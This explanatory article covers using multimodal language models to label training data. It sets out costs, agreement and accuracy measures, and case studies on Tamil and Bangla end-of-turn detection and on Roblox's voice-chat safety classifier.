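# Multimodal language models as annotators of training data: cost, reliability of labels and ways to check them

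## How a model labels training data offline, and how its labels are scored

Most classifiers learn from recordings, texts or pictures, each labelled with the answer the classifier should give. Producing these labels is called annotation, and until a few years ago people did nearly all of it. Developers now often use a multimodal large language model (MLLM), which accepts audio, images or video as well as text. The MLLM labels a stored dataset once, in bulk, and the developer trains a smaller model, the student model, on those labels. The MLLM is called an offline annotator because it does not run in the finished system.

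Running the large model in the product itself, instead of a student, would be too slow for many uses. Software that detects when a caller has stopped speaking needs an answer within a fraction of a second, but a large model on a distant server must first receive the sound and then write its reply one token at a time (tokens are the small pieces of text and sound that such models process). The developer would also have to pay for the large model on every call.

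A product built on another company's model also raises a privacy problem, because it sends its users' voices to that company. The terms for using that data vary. Google uses what developers submit on the free tier of its Gemini models to improve its products, but not what they submit on the paid tier. Wang, Stevens and colleagues point out in *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)* (2024) that an organisation can keep sensitive data under its own control by using open models, which anyone can download. Offline annotation still sends the training clips to the annotator, but it limits the exposure to a dataset that the developer picked beforehand.

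### The procedure

The work starts with a written definition of each label. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) uses one example throughout, the task of scoring how specific a student's study goal is, from 0 to 2. A student who mentions only preparing for the tutorial gets 0. One who names the day and promises to read all the materials gets 1, and one who gives the number of articles and where the course assigns them gets 2. Without those examples, two careful people could easily disagree about what separates a 1 from a 2, and a model would have no better basis for its label. The definitions and examples form a codebook, which later supplies most of the model's instructions.

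Fang and colleagues also advise deciding in advance how closely the model's labels must match human ones to be fit for their purpose. A developer who sets the threshold after seeing the score will tend to choose one the model already meets.

Gold labels are the human labels used as the reference for scoring. They have to stay out of the prompt's examples and out of any training data, or the score will overstate the labels' accuracy. One way to save money is to have a different model draft the gold labels and people verify them. Fang and colleagues list this as an option, but Wang and colleagues warn that annotators can rely too heavily on a model's suggestions, so gold labels made this way may repeat the model's mistakes.

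The form of the question affects both the accuracy of the labels and the computing time. In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen3-VL label the objects in photographs. When they asked an open question, the model often gave labels outside the list of categories, which are useless for training. When they supplied the whole list and asked which objects were present, the model found 94% of the true labels, but only 68% of the labels it gave were right. Asking a separate yes-or-no question for each of the 80 categories changed those figures to 90% and 77%, but took about fourteen times as much computing time.

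Xie and colleagues' explanation is that when a model writes a list, each word depends on the words before it, so after "car" and "truck" it may add a bus that is not there. A separate yes-or-no question lacks this influence, and the model then tends to miss objects that are small or half hidden. They got the best labels by having the model list candidates first, then using yes-or-no questions to remove the wrong ones. With some further refinements, this raised the share of correct labels to 85%, while the share of true labels found fell to 87%. It took little more computing time than the list alone.

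Once the instructions are ready, the developer sends the items in bulk. Google's *Batch API* takes a file with one request per line, at half the standard price and with a target turnaround of 24 hours. A program then reads the answers into a table, which is easy if the request fixes their form. An example in Google's *Audio understanding* allows only "happy", "sad", "angry" or "neutral" in the field for emotion. With such a list, however, a frightened speaker will be given one of those four labels, and the table won't show that it doesn't fit. It also helps to record the prompt and the exact version of the model. Fang and colleagues note that suppliers can change their models without notice, and that small changes of wording can alter the labels.

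Before training, people label a sample of the machine-labelled items to estimate the error rate. This is a spot check, or a blind check if they do not see the machine's label. Systematic errors, which recur for one kind of item, are the ones to look for, because random errors partly cancel out over many examples. If the annotator marks every laughing speaker as happy, the student will learn to do the same, and more labels from that annotator will not help. Finally, the developer trains the student and scores it on separate human-labelled data. This downstream evaluation measures how useful the labels are for training, but it cannot reveal a mistake that the human test labels share.

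### Audio, transcript or metadata

A speech annotator may receive the recording, a transcript, or only metadata, such as the recording's length, the pause after the last word, or whether the other person then began to speak.

The recording holds the most information, but the model does not receive all of it. Google reduces audio to 16 kilobits per second and merges multiple channels into one, so a telephone recording with each speaker on a separate channel loses that separation. Labelling from a transcript loses tone of voice and usually hesitation, and is affected by any transcription errors, but it is cheaper. Ten seconds of speech come to about 25 words, or perhaps 35 text tokens, against 320 audio tokens at Google's rate. Some suppliers also charge more per token for audio. OpenAI's *gpt-audio* costs $32 per million audio tokens and $2.50 per million text tokens. A transcript can also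 be labelled by text models, whose prices vary widely. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna and $10 for GPT-6 Astra.

Metadata costs almost nothing to send and contains little information about how somebody spoke. But it can include what happened after the clip ended, which a live system could never get in time. An offline annotator may use this later information freely, as long as the student model can learn the label from the inputs it will have when it runs.

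### What the labels cost

For a job in bulk the arithmetic is:

total cost = runs × items × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) × batch discount + instruction design + gold labels

Labeling 100,000 ten-second audio clips in a batch with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, would cost $20 if each clip needed 680 tokens of instructions and a 40-token answer. Google counts 32 tokens per second of audio, so each clip is 320 tokens, which makes 1,000 input tokens with the instructions. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists batch prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens, half the regular prices of $0.30 and $2.50. The 100 million input tokens would therefore cost $15 and the 4 million output tokens $5.

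Google bills a model's written reasoning as output, so 400 tokens of reasoning per clip would raise that figure to $70. The same job on Gemini 4 Argon, at its December 2026 batch price, would cost $240. The bill could also fall, because the instructions repeat for every clip and Google takes 90% off the price of input it has recently processed and stored. According to Google Cloud's *Batch inference with Gemini*, that discount replaces the batch discount. Even so, if all 680 instruction tokens qualified, the input bill would drop from $15 to about $7.

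Human work costs much more than the model. Suppose a person needs 36 seconds per clip and earns $20 an hour, or 20 cents a label. Two people labelling the same 1,000 gold clips cost $400, and twenty hours of work on the instructions at $50 an hour cost $1,000. Failed runs can also add to the cost. Google does not charge for requests that end in an error code, but it does charge for well-formed answers to a badly worded question, so a developer who discovers after 100,000 clips that the instructions left out laughter has to pay for another run. With three full runs, the project costs $1,460, including $60 for the model.

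In this invented example, having one person label every clip would cost $20,000, a thousand times the price of a single machine run. Xie and colleagues give the same ratio for their image labels, but their figure mainly covers computing time. Human and machine labelling both need instructions and checks, and including these brings the totals to $21,400 and $1,460, a ratio of about fifteen to one. For small jobs, the machine's cost advantage can disappear. A team that labels its own clips might do without most of the written instructions and the separate gold set, which would make hand labelling cheaper up to about 7,000 clips. Fang and colleagues make the same point about smaller projects in general.

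Price is also a reason to train the student. A live product cannot wait 24 hours for its answers, so each clip costs the standard price, $0.0004 in this example, or about $146,000 a year at a million clips a day. The student also costs money to run, but a small classifier needs far less computing.

All these prices will soon be out of date. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 per question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later. Such estimates vary a lot with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

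The 13-fold figure may not fully carry over to annotation. The benchmarks behind it cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, and Roodman and Bye caution against reading the numbers as exact. They also found that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly over time, by 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. Many labelling tasks are probably already in that slower period, because cheap models can do them. The price of an individual model can also rise. Gemini 3.8 Flash will double in price on January 1, 2027, when an introductory offer ends. Tokens account for only $60 of the invented $1,460 budget, so even free tokens would barely change the total.

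### Measures of agreement and accuracy

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two labellers give the same label. It is easy to understand but can mislead badly when one label is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 clips contain a threat, and a labeller marks every clip "no threat" without listening. It agrees with the gold labels on 950 clips, or 95%.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

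κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the gold labels and the lazy labeller's labels would match if both were assigned at their usual rates without regard to the clip. The gold labels are negative 95% of the time and the lazy labeller's 100% of the time, so they would match on "negative" for 0.95 × 1 = 95% of clips and on "positive" for 0.05 × 0 = 0%. Observed agreement is also 95%, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

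Krippendorff's alpha is instead 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected between two labels drawn at random from everyone's pooled labels. For two labellers, it is usually close to kappa. Its advantages are that it works for any number of labellers, allows missing labels, and can give small differences on a scale less weight than large ones.

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. With two labels, chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of positives across the two labellers. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 because kappa can be very low when one label dominates, even if the labellers agree on almost everything. The drawback of AC1 is that it stays close to raw agreement in such cases.

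Precision and recall treat the gold labels as the truth, rather than treating both sets of labels alike. Precision is the share of items the model labels positive that are actually positive, and recall is the share of actual positives that the model labels positive. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. With more than two classes, developers often average F1 over the classes, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one.

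The table compares the lazy labeller with one that does some work: it finds 40 of the 50 positives and raises 60 false alarms.

| Measure | Always "negative" | Finds 40 of 50, with 60 false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw agreement | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.50 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Precision | undefined | 0.40 |
| Recall | 0 | 0.80 |
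| F1 | 0 | 0.53 |

Raw agreement and AC1 both put the useless labeller first. For rare labels, then, neither is much use without recall and precision beside it.

Fang and colleagues recommend balancing the gold set across the categories, which makes sense because a rare label might otherwise appear only a handful of times. But precision depends on the proportion of positives in the set. On a gold set with 500 positives and 500 negatives, the second labeller in the table would find 400 of the positives and wrongly flag about 32 negatives, for a precision of 93%, compared with 40% on the real mix. A developer with a balanced gold set therefore has to reweight the result to the real proportions before relying on it.

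All of these scores also depend on the quality of the human labels. Suppose two people each get one yes-or-no label in ten wrong, independently of each other. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. A model that was always right would agree with each of them on 90%, and a model could score 95% against one of them only by repeating some of that person's mistakes. So researchers need to measure how often people agree with each other before they score a model. In the pilot for the study-goal example, four annotators with PhD-level expertise agreed at above 0.85, and Fang and colleagues therefore expected about the same from a model. When people agree only moderately, as they often do on hate speech, a near-perfect match with one set of human labels is not a sensible goal.

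### Early comparisons with human annotators

The idea that a general-purpose chatbot could replace paid annotators took hold in 2023, when Gilardi and colleagues compared ChatGPT with workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, ChatGPT judged the relevance, stance, topic and framing of texts better than the workers did, at about a twentieth of the cost per label. But crowd workers are a fairly low standard for comparison, and Wang and colleagues note that researchers had studied professional annotators much less.

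In *Are large language models good annotators?*, Mohta, Ak and colleagues (2023) applied the stricter test of training student models on human labels and on labels from language models. The students trained on human labels consistently performed better, and the language models labelled much less well in languages other than English.

In 2024, *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* compared labels from the open model LLaVA-NeXT with the original human labels on 1,000 pictures from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces labelled for attributes such as glasses or a smile. The two agreed 79.5% of the time, and the machine labels cost less than 1% as much. After a new round of annotation on the disputed cases and a majority vote, agreement rose to 89.1%. Nearly half of the disputes were therefore resolved in the model's favor, which suggests that some of the original labels were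 wrong. But because only disputed cases were rechecked, mistakes that the model shared with the original annotator still counted as agreement, so the procedure could raise the model's score but not lower it.

By 2026 the gap that Mohta and colleagues found had narrowed a great deal, at least for everyday objects. On the photographs with 80 common categories, Xie and colleagues' student model scored 82.8 in mean average precision, a standard score for image tagging, when trained on their best machine labels and 83.3 when trained on human labels. Label quality dropped sharply on a second collection with many uncommon or ambiguous categories, such as "mask", "tape" and "marker". Students trained on machine labels still did better than those trained on human labels in some of these categories, which Xie and colleagues attributed to mistakes by the human annotators.

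## End-of-turn labels for Tamil telephone speech

A voice agent, a program that talks with callers, has to decide at every pause whether the caller has finished or is still thinking. The simplest method is to reply after a fixed length of silence. Shortening that silence speeds up every reply but makes the agent interrupt more callers who pause to think. An end-of-turn detector is a small classifier that labels the last few seconds of the caller's voice "complete" or "incomplete", so the agent can reply quickly to a finished turn and otherwise keep waiting.

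Smart Turn v3 is a free detector of this kind, small enough to run on an ordinary processor. Daily's *Announcing Smart Turn v3 with CPU inference in just 12ms* lists 23 languages, not including Tamil, with accuracies from 81% in Vietnamese to 97% in Turkish. Santhoshkumar (2026) built a detector for Tamil and published the labelling mistakes along with the results in *TamilEOT*.

### Labels from rules

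The audio came from 116 Tamil telephone calls in a public collection from IIT Madras. Each speaker in a call was recorded in a separate file, so nobody had to work out who was talking. Santhoshkumar used a speech detector to find the points where someone stopped speaking. Filters then removed crosstalk, very short utterances, and handovers where the other person only said something like "okay". That left 16,213 clips, and looser filters later added 2,272 more. Each clip holds up to eight seconds of one speaker's voice and ends 200 milliseconds after the speech stops.

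Two rules supplied the first labels. They labelled a clip complete if the other person took over, and incomplete if the same person went on talking and the pause fell inside a single segment of the transcript. Rules like these cost nothing and are common. For example, *The Importance of Speech Genre for End-of-Turn Detector Training* (2026) marks the end of a turn in call-centre recordings where the other speaker takes over or the call ends.

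In Santhoshkumar's blind test of the rules, a person listened once to each of 197 clips, about half from each rule, without seeing the label or any other information. The listener agreed with the rule on 94 of 98 handovers (95.9%) but only 44 of 99 pauses (44.4%). The other 55 pauses sounded finished to the listener.

Santhoshkumar calls the second figure "below chance", because a coin toss would match half the time. The rules were still somewhat informative, since the listener heard an unfinished utterance in 44% of the pauses and only 4% of the handovers. But they matched the listener on 70.1% of all clips, less than the 75.6% that would have matched if every clip had been labelled "complete".

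### Two meanings of "finished"

Suppose a caller says "I paid on Monday", pauses, and then adds "The receipt is in my email." At the pause, the sentence is grammatically finished, but the caller still has more to say. Santhoshkumar therefore distinguishes whether an utterance is grammatically finished from whether the speaker intends to continue. Smart Turn's training data uses the first criterion, as did the listener. The pause rule was closer to the second, but it measured it poorly because the label depended on where a transcriber had chosen to start a new segment.

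The handover rule worked much better because the other person had heard the turn and acted on it. Pauses rarely come with such evidence because, as Umair and de Ruiter (2026) explain in *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking*, a recording shows little sign that a listener could have spoken but kept quiet. They used data from an experiment in which 118 people heard recordings of a single speaker and said "hmm" or "yes" wherever they felt they could respond. About 59 people heard each of the 55 recordings. From their responses, Umair and de Ruiter marked 842 of 5,195 word positions as places where a reply would fit. Such responses are better evidence than a rule or a single listener's judgment, but collecting them for a whole training set would be expensive.

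Other researchers label pauses differently. *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders* (2026) ignores short pauses by the same speaker and treats longer ones as the ends of completed utterances, the opposite of the Tamil pause rule. The paper's rule would have matched the listener on 55 of 99 clips if applied to every pause in the Tamil sample, which is hardly an improvement. *TurnBench* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) counts a pause as unfinished whenever the same speaker resumes.

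The choice of question affects callers. In the finished Tamil dataset, more than half of the roughly 10,400 pauses inside a transcript segment are labelled "complete", although the same person went on talking. If an agent replied instantly at those points, even a detector with a perfect score on these labels might cause it to interrupt callers between sentences. Santhoshkumar kept the first question because Smart Turn already used it, and adding data labelled by the second would have trained the model to answer two different questions. That is a sensible reason when building a replacement for Smart Turn, but it doesn't show which question serves callers better.

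Rule-based labels have had other systematic errors. For *People Making Conversation* (2026), human reviewers checked 11 conversations that software had divided into turns. They reclassified 226 of the 1,260 turns (18%) as backchannels, which are brief responses such as "uh-huh" that do not take over the conversation. The software had accepted only sounds of at most one second and two words as backchannels, while the reviewers used a broader definition. In *Audio-Visual Turn-taking Prediction in Cocktail Party Scenarios* (2026), correcting the automatic labels by hand did not change the ranking of the models compared, but systematic errors like these do more harm in training data.

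Santhoshkumar also tried to improve the rules by adding more information. A classifier using every structural, textual and metadata feature in the pipeline predicted the listener's judgement with an AUC of 0.637. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen complete clip higher than a randomly chosen incomplete one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Since these features predicted the judgement poorly, better labels would have to come from the audio.

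### Comparing seven models on the same clips

Santhoshkumar gave the 197 clips to seven of Google's Gemini models. Each got the same prompt and the audio, without a transcript or the old label. The last row of the table is a baseline calculated from the listener's judgements.

| Labeller, cheapest model first | Estimated cost for the full set | Agreement, pauses only | Agreement, all 197 clips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
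| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $1.18 | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $5.77 | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | $9.10 | 97.0% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $11.82 | 92.9% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $13.50 | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | $17.09 | 90.9% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | $41.17 | 93.9% | 96.4% |
| The two rules | – | 44.4% | 70.1% |
| Always "complete" | – | 55.6% | 75.6% |

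Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which labelled 100,000 clips for $20 in the earlier cost example, did worse than the rules. Choosing it for its price would have saved a developer about $4.60 but left the dataset with unreliable labels. Paying more did not reliably improve the labels, since the most expensive model scored no higher than two of the Flash models.

The top three models are too close to separate. Gemini 3.7 Flash matched the listener on 192 clips and the next two on 190 each. Santhoshkumar compared Gemini with each of the other two using McNemar's test, which counts only the clips where one model matched the listener and the other did not. If two models are equally good, each of those clips is equally likely to favor either one. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the models are equal, and researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they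 claim a difference. The two p-values were 0.75 and 0.73, which in the exact form of the test correspond to splits of 6 to 4 and 5 to 3.

With only ten such clips, the test required a split of at least 9 to 1 to show a difference. It could not have detected a difference of a point or two in accuracy, so "indistinguishable" does not rule one out. Santhoshkumar treated the result as a tie and chose the cheapest of the three, which also had the highest score.

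The 97.5% itself is uncertain because it comes from a sample. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for a proportion close to 0 or 1, gives a 95% range for it:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 192/197, n = 197 and z = 1.96, the range is 94.2% to 98.9%. Over 16,213 clips, that means between about 180 and 940 labels that the listener would have disputed. Pauses made up half of the sample but 71% of the full set, though reweighting for this only lowers the estimate to 97.3%. Picking the best of seven scores also biases the estimate slightly upward, because the highest of several close scores is usually a little inflated by chance. Testing the winner on a fresh sample of clips would have removed that bias.

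Overall agreement also doesn't show which way a model errs. The dataset's page, *tamil-eot* by santhosh-005 (Santhoshkumar's user name), adds each model's precision on the label "incomplete", which was 93.9% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 88.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Together with the agreement scores, these figures imply that the 3.7 model labelled 49 clips incomplete, 46 of them correctly, and missed two of the 48 unfinished clips. The 3.6 model wrongly labelled more clips incomplete but missed only one unfinished clip. Missing an unfinished turn teaches the student model to interrupt, which Santhoshkumar considers the worse mistake, so by that measure the 3.6 model did marginally better. The evidence is very weak, though, because there are only 48 unfinished clips, and the Wilson interval for the share that the 3.7 model finds is 86% to 99%.

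The final bill for labeling the 16,213 clips was $5.69, or $0.00035 per label. The 2,272 later clips cost another $0.78. At the estimated rates, comparing all seven models would have cost about $1.20. At the 20 cents per label assumed in the earlier example, the 197 human labels would cost $39, about seven times as much as the 16,213 machine labels.

At the current batch price for Gemini 3.7 Flash, eight seconds of audio make up about a quarter of the cost per label, and the instructions and the model's answers presumably make up the rest. Google Cloud lists Gemini 3.6 Flash at the same price per token, so the higher estimate for that model probably reflects longer answers. Both prices double on January 1, 2027, which would raise the cost of the job to about $11.

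### The errors that remained

Relabeling reversed 53% of the pause rule's labels, close to the 56% that the listener had disputed. The share of clips labeled complete rose from 29% to 65%.

Relabelling also weakened a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but would not help in real use. A pause inside a transcript segment must have speech on both sides, so the pause rule had drawn its clips from longer utterances, and a student model could have learned to predict the label from length. Santhoshkumar measured the problem with Cohen's d, the difference between the two classes' averages in standard deviations. It shrank from −0.33 to −0.09 for the duration of the speech before the pause, and from −0.46 to −0.17 for the share of the clip that contained voice.

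A broader test used a deliberately weak classifier to predict the labels from ten crude features of each clip, such as loudness, duration and the balance of high and low frequencies. The classifier received nothing about intonation or how the voice changed over time. If it can predict the labels well, the student can probably use the same shortcuts. Its AUC was 0.601 on the old labels and 0.622 on the new ones. By this measure the shortcuts became slightly more predictive, although Santhoshkumar considers both values close enough to chance to pass.

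An AUC of 0.62 is somewhat above chance, but this does not necessarily indicate a flaw in the data, because people may really speak more quietly as they finish. The student described below reached 0.921, so these ten features cannot explain most of its success. The test does not check for shortcuts outside those features or whether the labels are right.

To estimate how many labels were still wrong, Santhoshkumar divided the clips by whether the rules and Gemini agreed. In the listener's sample, 99.3% of the undisputed labels were right and 93.5% of the disputed ones. The undisputed clips make up 62.3% of the test set and the disputed ones 37.7%, so the overall estimate is:

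0.623 × 99.3% + 0.377 × 93.5% = 97.1%

Santhoshkumar calls this the label-noise ceiling. A student that scored much above 97.1% on these labels would have to be repeating some of Gemini's mistakes. However, the estimate rests on only five errors, one in 135 undisputed clips and four in 62 disputed ones. The Wilson interval for label accuracy in the disputed group runs from about 85% to 97%, and at the bottom of that range the ceiling would be nearer 94%.

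The listener also made mistakes. On three clips, all seven models disagreed with the human label, and when Santhoshkumar, who worked alone, went back to the audio, he found that the models were right. The published figures use the corrected labels. If that includes the comparison above, each model gained three clips, and Gemini 3.7 Flash had originally matched the listener on 189 of 197, or 95.9%. Correcting obvious mistakes is reasonable, but this way of finding them can only raise the models' scores, as with the rechecked celebrity photographs in the previous section. Nobody rechecked the clips where the models and the listener agreed, and the second hearing was not blind because the models' disagreement had prompted it.

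With only one listener, it is also unknown how often two Tamil speakers would agree. Jiang and colleagues had three people label every segment of 30 hours of studio conversation and measured their agreement at 0.78 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several labellers.

Their annotators mostly differed over overlapping speech, so the figure does not apply directly to pauses in Tamil. The high agreement with Gemini is some evidence that the Tamil listener was consistent, because no model could have matched random mistakes. But the listener and the models could still share a bias.

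### What the student's score can show

Santhoshkumar trained the students on 71 calls, used 15 more to choose between versions, and tested on 4,168 clips from the remaining 30. Labelling every test clip "complete" scores 63.08%. Smart Turn v3.2, which had no Tamil training, scored 70.30%, and the larger of the two students scored 86.13%.

Tamil training accounts for only part of that 15.8-point gain. The larger student has two and a half times as many parameters as Smart Turn, and the student the same size as Smart Turn scored 83.71%. Smart Turn's cut-off between "complete" and "incomplete" was also poor for Tamil, and the best possible cut-off would have raised its score to 74.23%. This puts the gain from Tamil training at roughly 9 to 13 points, which is still large. Most of that gain came on pauses by the same speaker, where a timer is least useful.

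Gemini labelled both the training set and the test set, so the 86.13% measures the student's agreement with Gemini. Any labelling habits the student learned from Gemini can raise that score. If 2.9% of the test labels are wrong, the student's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 83% to 89%. A full downstream evaluation would need a test set labelled by people.

The score also varies by chance. Santhoshkumar trained the larger student three times with the same settings and random seed, and got 86.23%, 85.63% and 85.36%, a spread of 0.87 points. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and these small differences grow over thousands of training steps. The released model is a compressed version of the best run and scores 86.13%.

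Santhoshkumar treats any difference below about one point as noise. The three scores have a standard deviation of 0.45 points, so a difference between two single runs would have to exceed about 1.2 points to be distinguishable from noise, though three runs are too few to estimate that threshold precisely. Several experiments produced much smaller differences. For example, adding 19.9% more training clips changed the score by 0.03 points.

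This limits what can be learned about labels from a student trained on them. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash differed by two clips in 197, and training a student on each model's labels would almost certainly not show which was better. Averaging many runs would help but take more computing time. Checking the labels directly takes less and shows what kind of mistake the annotator makes.

Santhoshkumar also trained the student only on clips where the rules and Gemini agreed, and accuracy clearly fell, by 5.11 points. Many of the discarded clips were pauses after a finished sentence, so the student probably had too few examples of them. It also had less data overall. *Easy Turn* (2025) uses a similar filter for Mandarin, keeping only utterances that two models, given the text, both label complete or both label incomplete. Such filtering removes errors, but it can also remove the difficult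 cases that are most useful for training.

Santhoshkumar does not report a student trained on the old rule labels, so the number of points gained for the $5.69 is unknown. A fair comparison would again need human test labels, because using Gemini's would bias the result towards the student trained on them. All the audio also comes from one collection of call-centre recordings. Call-centre agents speak in about half the clips, and the same agents probably appear in both the training and the test calls, though the collection does not identify speakers.

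Performance in a live system is lower still. Santhoshkumar replayed 500 of the test pauses through the software a working agent would use. It cut the clips about 90 milliseconds later than in the dataset, and the smaller student's accuracy on the same clips fell from 86.12% to 83.51%. On 39 of the 500 pauses, the software never ran the detector.

### BanglaTurn: correcting labels without a record

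In *BanglaTurn*, Maruf (2026) used far more human labour on a similar dataset but learned less about the machine's accuracy. The dataset holds 35,374 clips of Bangla podcasts. Each clip had one proposed label from software that detects changes of speaker and another from Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which also transcribed the clip. Maruf, a native speaker, then listened to every clip while viewing both labels and the transcript, and confirmed or corrected the label.

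Maruf overwrote the wrong labels without keeping a log, so the paper cannot report what share of labels the check changed or how often Gemini's proposals were wrong. Even a log would have understated Gemini's error rate, because people tend to accept a plausible label when they see one. Maruf's own error rate is also unknown because there was no second annotator.

The Bangla test clips average 9.7 seconds. If the rest are similar, playing the whole dataset once takes about 95 hours, compared with 26 minutes for the 197 Tamil clips. The Bangla labels may well be better because a person listened to every clip. But labelling a few hundred clips blind beforehand would have measured Gemini's accuracy, and saving its proposed labels in a separate column would have recorded every correction. Santhoshkumar's dataset keeps both the rule's label and Gemini's label for every clip.

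The two Bangla proposals also differed in meaning. The speaker-change rule depended on whether someone else spoke next, while Gemini's definition of "complete" was that the speaker had fully expressed the intent. The two would therefore disagree, without either making a mistake, when a speaker finished one sentence and went on to another. Maruf settled such disagreements by listening to the clip without the audio that followed, although the dataset defines an incomplete clip as one after which the same speaker carries on.

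Maruf's student model scored 84.33% (95% range 80.3% to 88.1%) on 319 test clips, against 69.28% for Smart Turn v3. Maruf checked the labels and also deliberately picked difficult clips, from a podcast that was not in the training data.

The Bangla clips also contain a shortcut, the length of the silence at the end. Complete clips end where the next speaker begins, with a median silence of 0.001 seconds, while incomplete clips end at a pause, with a median of 0.051 seconds. A simple classifier that used only this silence scored 63.32% on a test set where guessing scores about 50%. The student's much higher score must come mostly from something else, but Maruf acknowledges that the silence may account for part of it. In the Tamil dataset, every clip ends with the same 200 milliseconds of audio after the speech, so a model can't use the length of the silence to tell complete clips from incomplete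 ones.

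## Machine labels for a voice chat safety classifier at Roblox

Roblox, an online gaming platform with voice chat, has trained a classifier on far more machine-labelled speech than the Tamil and Bangla projects used. The classifier checks millions of minutes of voice chat a day for breaches of the platform's rules, such as bullying or racist abuse. Another model then chooses the consequence, usually a warning at first. Roblox has released three versions of the classifier for anyone to download, in 2024, 2025 and June 2026.

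When the project began, Roblox had almost no labelled recordings. According to Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety*, people would have needed years to label the thousands of hours required for each language. Roblox instead transcribed the speech and labelled the transcripts with its existing filter for written chat, which was trained on text that people had labelled.

### The labelling pipeline

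Software cuts each recording into pieces at the silences. An open-source speech recogniser then transcribes the pieces, and a text filter gives each transcript one or more labels, such as profanity or bullying. The filter combines an extended version of DistilBERT, a small language model, with fixed rules that match patterns in the text. The labels therefore come from a chain of smaller models rather than an MLLM, and the filter works only from the transcript, without the audio.

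*Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment* (Liu, Nandwana and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this pipeline that also splits the pieces into sentences. It discards anything shorter than a second as too short to judge, but this might also remove one-word insults.

Roblox used thousands of processor cores to label tens of thousands of hours of audio within weeks. Transcribing all live chat in the same way would have been too slow and expensive, so the student model classifies the audio without a transcript. A compact version took 50 milliseconds to process each second of audio.

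An MLLM could now do this labelling from the audio at a moderate price. Version 3 used 250,000 hours of machine-labelled speech, or 90 million clips if each lasts ten seconds. Labelling them at the $0.00035 per label that the Tamil project paid would cost about $32,000. Paying people $20 an hour to listen once to version 3's 29,000 hours of human-labelled speech would cost $580,000. A platform might still prefer to run its own models for privacy.

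Roblox accepted some mistakes in the training labels, since a student model can learn from a large dataset that is mostly right. It used human labels for the final test because machine labels would have caused the same problem there as in the Tamil test set. Testing also takes much less data. Liu and colleagues trained on 4,080 hours of English and tested on 493, with several people labelling each test clip. Roblox's moderators could supply these labels because they were already classifying abuse reports. Using machine labels for training meant that people had to listen to less abuse.

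### What a transcript leaves out

*Voice Toxicity Detection Using Multi-task Learning* (Nandwana, He and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the pipeline, notes that toxicity in speech depends on volume and tone as well as words. If someone says "nice job" with open contempt, the filter will probably label the transcript harmless. The student model receives the audio, but training on that label teaches it to ignore the contempt.

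Liu and colleagues found that student models trained on these labels did much worse in some categories than in others. They measured average precision, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A classifier that guesses at random scores about the share of positives in the test set. Their basic student scored 93.8% for profanity and 66.3% for racism, but only 37.2% for bullying and 35.4% for dating and sexting. They point out that profanity and racism depend more on keywords, and the other two more on meaning.

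Part of the gap comes from how common each category is, since profanity makes up 64% of the English test hours and bullying 15%. The keyword explanation is also plausible, because racism scored much higher than bullying despite making up only 11% of the hours. These are the student model's scores, so they don't show whether the pipeline mislabelled the bullying or the student failed to learn from correct labels.

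Better transcription would fix only some of the errors. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) reports that 21% of the automatic transcripts of 1,954 English and Spanish clips were inaccurate. Correcting them slightly improved the overall scores of text-based classifiers. It barely changed how often the classifiers wrongly flagged clips that mentioned a social group, such as women or Muslims, so those errors came mostly from the classifiers themselves. If a text filter made the same errors, any student model trained on its labels would learn them.

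Bell and colleagues also compared two versions of one classifier, both trained on speech and text. The version given both the recording and the transcript raised fewer false alarms on clips mentioning social groups than the version given only the transcript, but it had the lowest F1 of the four systems they tested.

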